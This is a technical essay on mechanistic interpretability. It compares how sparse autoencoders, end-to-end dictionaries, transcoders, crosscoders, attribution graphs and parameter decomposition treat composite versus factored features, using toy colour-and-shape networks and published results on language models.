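Patching shows whether the output depends on $w$, but not which later components respond to it. A researcher can look for those components in the weights. A neuron or output first computes a weighted sum of the activation, $r \cdot x$, so the vector $r$ is its reading direction. Comparing $r$ with $u$, $v$ and $w$ shows what that neuron or output takes from the layer. An attention head has several reading directions because it uses separate weights to read the current token and earlier tokens.

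### Comparing a reader with the parts and the conjunction

In each of the four test networks, the only reader is the output.

| Network | Weight on $u$ | Weight on $v$ | Weight on $w$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Later-conjunction | 1 | 1 | 0 | subtract 1, apply ReLU |
| Unused-conjunction | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Used-conjunction | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

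Only the used-conjunction network has a reader with any weight on $w$. The unused-conjunction network also contains $w$, but its output ignores that direction.

The later-conjunction network has the same weights as the separate-parts network, so the weights alone are not enough to identify its output as a conjunction. The two networks differ in the next step, where the later-conjunction network's reader joins the two parts by applying a threshold that only a blue square exceeds.

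The product $r \cdot \Delta$ of the reading direction and the interaction contrast measures how much interaction reaches the reader. It is 1 in the used-conjunction network and 0 in the other three.

Gradients can also reveal the threshold. In the separate-parts network, the gradient of the output is $u + v$ on every input. In the later-conjunction network, it is $u + v$ on a blue square but zero when neither part is present. Weights show only direct connections, but gradients also capture effects on components many layers away. These components may receive $w$ only after another component has copied it to a new direction.

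Comparing readers with the composite latent's decoder vector, without using the contrast, can give the wrong answer. With unit-length decoder vectors, the dot product of the reading direction and the decoder vector is 1.41 in the separate-parts and later-conjunction networks, 1.15 in the unused-conjunction network and 0.58 in the used-conjunction network. The used-conjunction network has the weakest match even though it is the only one whose output depends on $w$, because two thirds of the decoder vector's squared length comes from parts that its reader does not respond to.

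In a real network, the measured contrast may overlap with $u$ and $v$. A later component that reads only blue would then seem to read the conjunction, so the researcher should report separately how much of the match comes from outside the plane spanned by $u$ and $v$. Some components will match by chance, so this comparison needs random directions as a baseline, just as decomposing a decoder vector does.

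### Weights and effects in language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared what later layers read with both the parts and the conjunction signal of a composite latent in a language model. One may well exist under another name, since few researchers use this vocabulary. Liu and Deng (2026) come close in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, though they study latents in general. They multiplied each latent's decoder vector by the query and key weights of the next attention layer, which shows whether the latent affects what a token attends to or how much attention it attracts. They also multiplied the decoder vector by the model's output weights to find which next words the latent makes more likely.

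A latent's weights can predict its effect on the model's output. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the latents had weights that promoted a coherent group of words, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "chilled". Liu and Deng then tested these predictions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by switching latents off. They compared each latent with another of similar strength that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the first latent had the larger effect on the score of its predicted word. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

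Comparing a latent directly with the output weights misses any effect it has through other components. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the first layers promoted a coherent group of words, while over half did in the last layer, presumably because latents in early layers affect the output mainly indirectly.

For a composite latent, these products would mix the effects of blue, square and their conjunction, since all three can contribute to the decoder vector. A researcher would learn more by calculating the products separately for $u$, $v$ and $w$, and by also comparing those directions with the input weights of MLP neurons.

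A latent's effect on later layers can also change from one input to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects of latents linked to facts, such as a city's country, often varied along a few directions, while the effects of latents linked to copying or following a rule were mostly scattered.

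Such variation is expected if later components often apply thresholds or combine a signal with others. In the later-conjunction network, for example, removing the blue signal changes the output for a blue square but not for a blue circle. A gradient from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model uses a latent in general. The additivity residual in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* can show that effects combine non-additively, but not which later component combines them.

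### Training a dictionary on the model's output

One can also train the dictionary on later computation, instead of checking afterwards what later layers read. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. They trained the autoencoder to minimise the difference between the model's original and new output probabilities, plus the usual L1 sparsity penalty. The reconstruction didn't have to match the activations.

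Under this objective, an autoencoder with no constant offset needs only one latent to reproduce the output of each of the four test networks exactly at the lowest L1 penalty.

| Network | When the latent fires | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-parts | blue, square or both | along $u + v$ |
| Later-conjunction | both together | along $u + v$ |
| Unused-conjunction | blue, square or both | along $u + v$ |
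| Used-conjunction | both together | along $w$ |

The autoencoder discards $w$ when the network doesn't use it, and separates $w$ from the parts in the used-conjunction network. An ordinary autoencoder would combine all three signals. The result also distinguishes the later-conjunction network from the used-conjunction network, although both have a latent that fires only on blue squares.

However, this doesn't solve the original colour-and-shape problem, in which one later component reads colour and another reads shape. Both signals then affect the output, so the reconstruction must contain both. Either a factored or a composite dictionary can reproduce the output perfectly, so the L1 penalty again favours the composite one.

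Braun and colleagues compared autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary one had an average of 69 active latents, while the one trained to preserve the model's output had 28. This suggests that ordinary autoencoders use many latents on structure that matters little for predictions.

But an autoencoder can also produce the right output through unusual computations, as a trained patch can. The dictionaries trained only on the output caused much larger errors in later activations, and training with a different random seed gave quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a version to match the activations of all later layers as well as the output. It had 37 active latents and was much more consistent between seeds.

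The extra requirement is a drawback for the present question. The residual stream can carry an unused $w$ all the way through the model, so training an autoencoder to match later activations favors keeping $w$. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this version may learn latents that matter less to the model's output.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using few active latents. If the MLP responds to colour and shape independently, it writes one vector for blue and another for square. A composite latent can write the sum of the two vectors, which lowers an L1 penalty as it does in an ordinary autoencoder. Training would therefore favour composite latents in a transcoder too.

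If an MLP neuron responds only to blue squares, a transcoder latent that does the same describes the neuron's behaviour correctly but may compute its activation differently. Suppose the neuron reads $w$, as in the used-conjunction network. The latent could read $w$ too, or it could add the blue and square signals and subtract 1. Both give the same values on every real input, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher who looked at the transcoder's encoder might conclude that the MLP computes the conjunction when an earlier layer had already computed it. The same uncertainty applies to the inputs to the addition features found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

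Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that a transcoder replaces part of the model, usually with far more units and sometimes with different nonlinearities. It can therefore learn internal structure that the original doesn't have.

A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers, with a separate decoder vector for each latent in each layer. If colour and shape remain separate across two layers, a composite latent can reconstruct both parts in both layers. If the penalty counts the length of each decoder vector, merging the parts reduces the penalty by about 1.17, twice the reduction of 0.59 in one layer. Adding layers therefore makes the penalty favour the composite latent more strongly.

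A commenter raised this problem with the team at Apollo Research, whose post had named transcoders and crosscoders as possible ways forward. The commenter imagined data on a complicated curve and an MLP that rotates the space without using the curve. Both methods would still learn a separate latent for each small piece of the curve. The commenter also saw no reason why either method would separate colour from shape if both layers allowed the same choice. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that the plain versions have problems similar to those of ordinary autoencoders, but still considered both methods a step in the right direction because transcoders and crosscoders use more information about the model.

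Their post also suggests decomposing several layers together and penalising the number of connections between latents. This would favour the factored form when later layers read colour and shape independently, because that form needs eight connections instead of thirty. But the penalty may be hard to use in practice. One of the researchers reported that training for sparse attributions, which estimate the strength of such connections, had been "very brittle" in a related project on decomposing weights.

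### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the active units in a model influence one another on a particular prompt. The usual calculation multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of a later unit with respect to that activation. To measure only direct influence, the researcher blocks the gradient from passing through other units in the graph. The calculation uses an existing dictionary, so it does not favor either factored or composite latents.

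The number of connections in a single graph doesn't help either. For a blue square, a composite latent has two connections, one to the colour reader and one to the shape reader. In a factored dictionary, the blue and square latents have one connection each, so the total is also two. The composite graph even looks simpler because it has one fewer unit. The factored dictionary's advantage appears only after a researcher combines the graphs for all fifteen kinds of object, when it has eight connections and the composite dictionary has thirty.

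With a factored dictionary, a single graph can also fail to show a conjunction. On a blue square, the connections from blue and square to the output each have strength 1 in both the separate-parts network and the later-conjunction network, because the threshold in the later-conjunction network affects the output but not the gradient above the threshold. Comparing this graph with one for blue alone reveals the threshold, since the connection from blue still has strength 1 in the separate-parts network but is absent in the later-conjunction network.

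Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution graphs track how strongly one unit influenced another but do not represent the function that connects them. Gradients can also underestimate influence when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, because small changes to its input then have little effect.

### Decomposing the weights

A model's weights contain its reading directions, so another approach is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed that the components should add up to the original weights, that the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and that each should be as simple as possible. It used gradients to choose the most important components for each input, then trained those components to reproduce the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*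 (2025) kept the same goals but found the components by switching off random combinations of those that seemed unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues extended this work to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into components that read one direction and write another. For every input, a second network predicts which components the model needs, and the others must be harmless whether they are on, off or partly on. Training tests this with random combinations of these settings and with combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

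The requirement gives the method a reason to prefer separate colours and shapes. Suppose a layer writes $p$ when it reads blue and $q$ when it reads square. Its weight matrix is

$$W = p\,u^\top + q\,v^\top .$$

The two terms are the factored components. If we added a composite component, $\frac{1}{2}(p + q)(u + v)^\top$, it would by itself give the correct output $p + q$ for a blue square, so the method would need only one component instead of two. But the output would also have to stay the same whether the blue and square components were on or off. If they were on, they would add another $p + q$ and double the output. The composite component therefore fails the test, and the factored form remains.

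If a reader does depend on a combination, the decomposition should show that too. In the later-conjunction network, the decomposition's objective favors a component that reads $u + v$, and the model needs that component only for blue squares. In the used-conjunction network, the component reads $w$. Unlike a transcoder latent, it can't read $u + v$ instead, because the components must add up to the real weights.

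The language model results fit this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues increased the maximum number of components eightfold, but the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In their transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, as one would expect if larger dictionaries kept creating narrower combinations. The stable number of components suggests that the method doesn't split them just because more are available, though it doesn't prove that they are correct.

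The protection against composites is still only approximate. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary components produced a KL divergence of 0.83 between the original and altered output probabilities. A 320-step search produced a divergence of 40.2, an almost complete change in the output. Some of these components therefore matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, since an unrestricted search can exploit tiny amounts of noise, but they would like much more of it than they achieved.

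The model also contains a clear example of a reader that joins two parts. One component of an attention layer responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs at the current token. Another responds to the word "it" at earlier tokens. The attention score multiplies their signals, so attention to the earlier word rises when both are present. Together they detect phrases such as "it is". They sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, as one would expect from a simple conjunction of two words.

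In another case, a layer's weights seem to read a combination that already exists. Several components in an MLP's output weights respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one of these components writes so that the model would predict "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked and had limited effects on other text, but they chose this example because the model had a few components specific to emoticons. The components read from the MLP's neurons, so the neurons must already distinguish a colon in an emoticon from other colons. Showing that the signal is more than the sum of "colon" and "informal text" would require a two-by-two comparison.

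Other later layers use only one part of a concept. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues traced one pathway from "princess" through a component that responds to female names and other words about women, and to some unrelated text. A later attention layer carries this signal to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. When they removed that layer's main output component, the top prediction became "his". This pathway seems to use "female" rather than "princess", but another part of the model might use the whole concept.

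### Readers that use different bases

Bushnaq uses this possibility to argue against looking for one correct dictionary. In his example, a language model represents a thousand animals in only fifty dimensions. The dimensions are attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and each animal is a particular combination of them.

Some circuits in the model look up facts about elephants, so they read the "elephant" direction. Others read single attributes. A circuit for allergies uses furriness, for example, and a circuit for economic growth may read the same size direction that represents an elephant's size. Each dictionary therefore makes some circuits simple and others complicated. The elephant circuit needs connections to about fifty latents if the dictionary contains attributes, and the allergy circuit needs connections to as many as a thousand if the dictionary contains animals.

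A dictionary with all 1,050 directions gives twice the correct activation, because the animals already account for all of it and so do the attributes. Halving every latent's activation would correct the total, but then the elephant circuit would seem to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the fifty attributes, and the attribute circuits would have connections to many animals. No dictionary of this kind contains the exact variables that every circuit uses.

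A circuit can still pick out elephants reliably when one animal is present at a time. If the animal directions are random, an elephant scores 1 along its own direction, while another animal typically scores about 0.14 above or below zero. The highest-scoring of the other 999 would usually reach about 0.44, so a threshold of 0.7 would separate elephants from the rest.

Bushnaq argues that the elephant direction is special because circuits read it, which a dictionary of attributes would hide. This responds to the objection that "elephant" is nothing more than its attributes, since the model can't represent an elephant independently of its usual size and colour. Bushnaq accepts that the model therefore has no separate concept of an elephant.

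Both sides describe the example correctly, but they use different standards for what counts as a feature. The activation is a sum of attributes, and the elephant circuit reads that sum and applies a threshold, like the reader in the later-conjunction network. The layer doesn't contain a genuine conjunctive feature as defined for the test networks. It would if elephants produced a signal beyond their attributes and a circuit used that signal.

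The same layer can feed into all of these readers. Suppose a blue square gives $u + v + w$, and three later neurons read it. The first reads only $u$, the second adds the blue and square signals and applies a threshold, and the third reads $w$. Removing $w$ affects only the third neuron, whose response is enough to make the conjunction genuine. But a blue latent is still the simplest description of what the first neuron reads. Whether the parts or the conjunction are used can therefore differ between readers of the same layer.

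### Adding up the combinations

If readers differ in this way, the choice of dictionary seems to matter. But one commenter on the Apollo Research post argued that the question is moot because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" add up to the effect of "red".

We can check this with a linear reader that has a weight of 3 on red, 1 on square, and 0 on blue and circle. In the first row of the table, each activation is the sum of a colour and a shape. In the second row, red squares also produce a conjunction signal $w$, with a reader weight of 2.

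| Activations | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of parts | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of parts, plus $w$ for red squares | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The commenter is essentially right about the first row. One red square and one red circle together contribute 7, with 6 coming from red and 1 from square. If the reader ignored shape, the whole total would come from red. Changing an object from blue to red raises the output by 3 whether it is a square or a circle, so a researcher can recover the effect of "red" from either dictionary.

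In the second row, the total is 9. Red still contributes 6 and square 1, but the remaining 2 comes from neither part alone. Changing an object from blue to red now raises the output by 5 for a square and by 3 for a circle, so the average of 4 is wrong for both. A composite dictionary still gives the correct output for each object, but a factored dictionary with no latent for $w$ would be wrong by 2 on every red square.

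The difference between 5 and 3 is $r \cdot \Delta$, so for a linear reader the objection holds exactly when this product is zero. A reader with a threshold needs a separate check, because the effect of red can depend on shape even when $r \cdot \Delta$ is zero.
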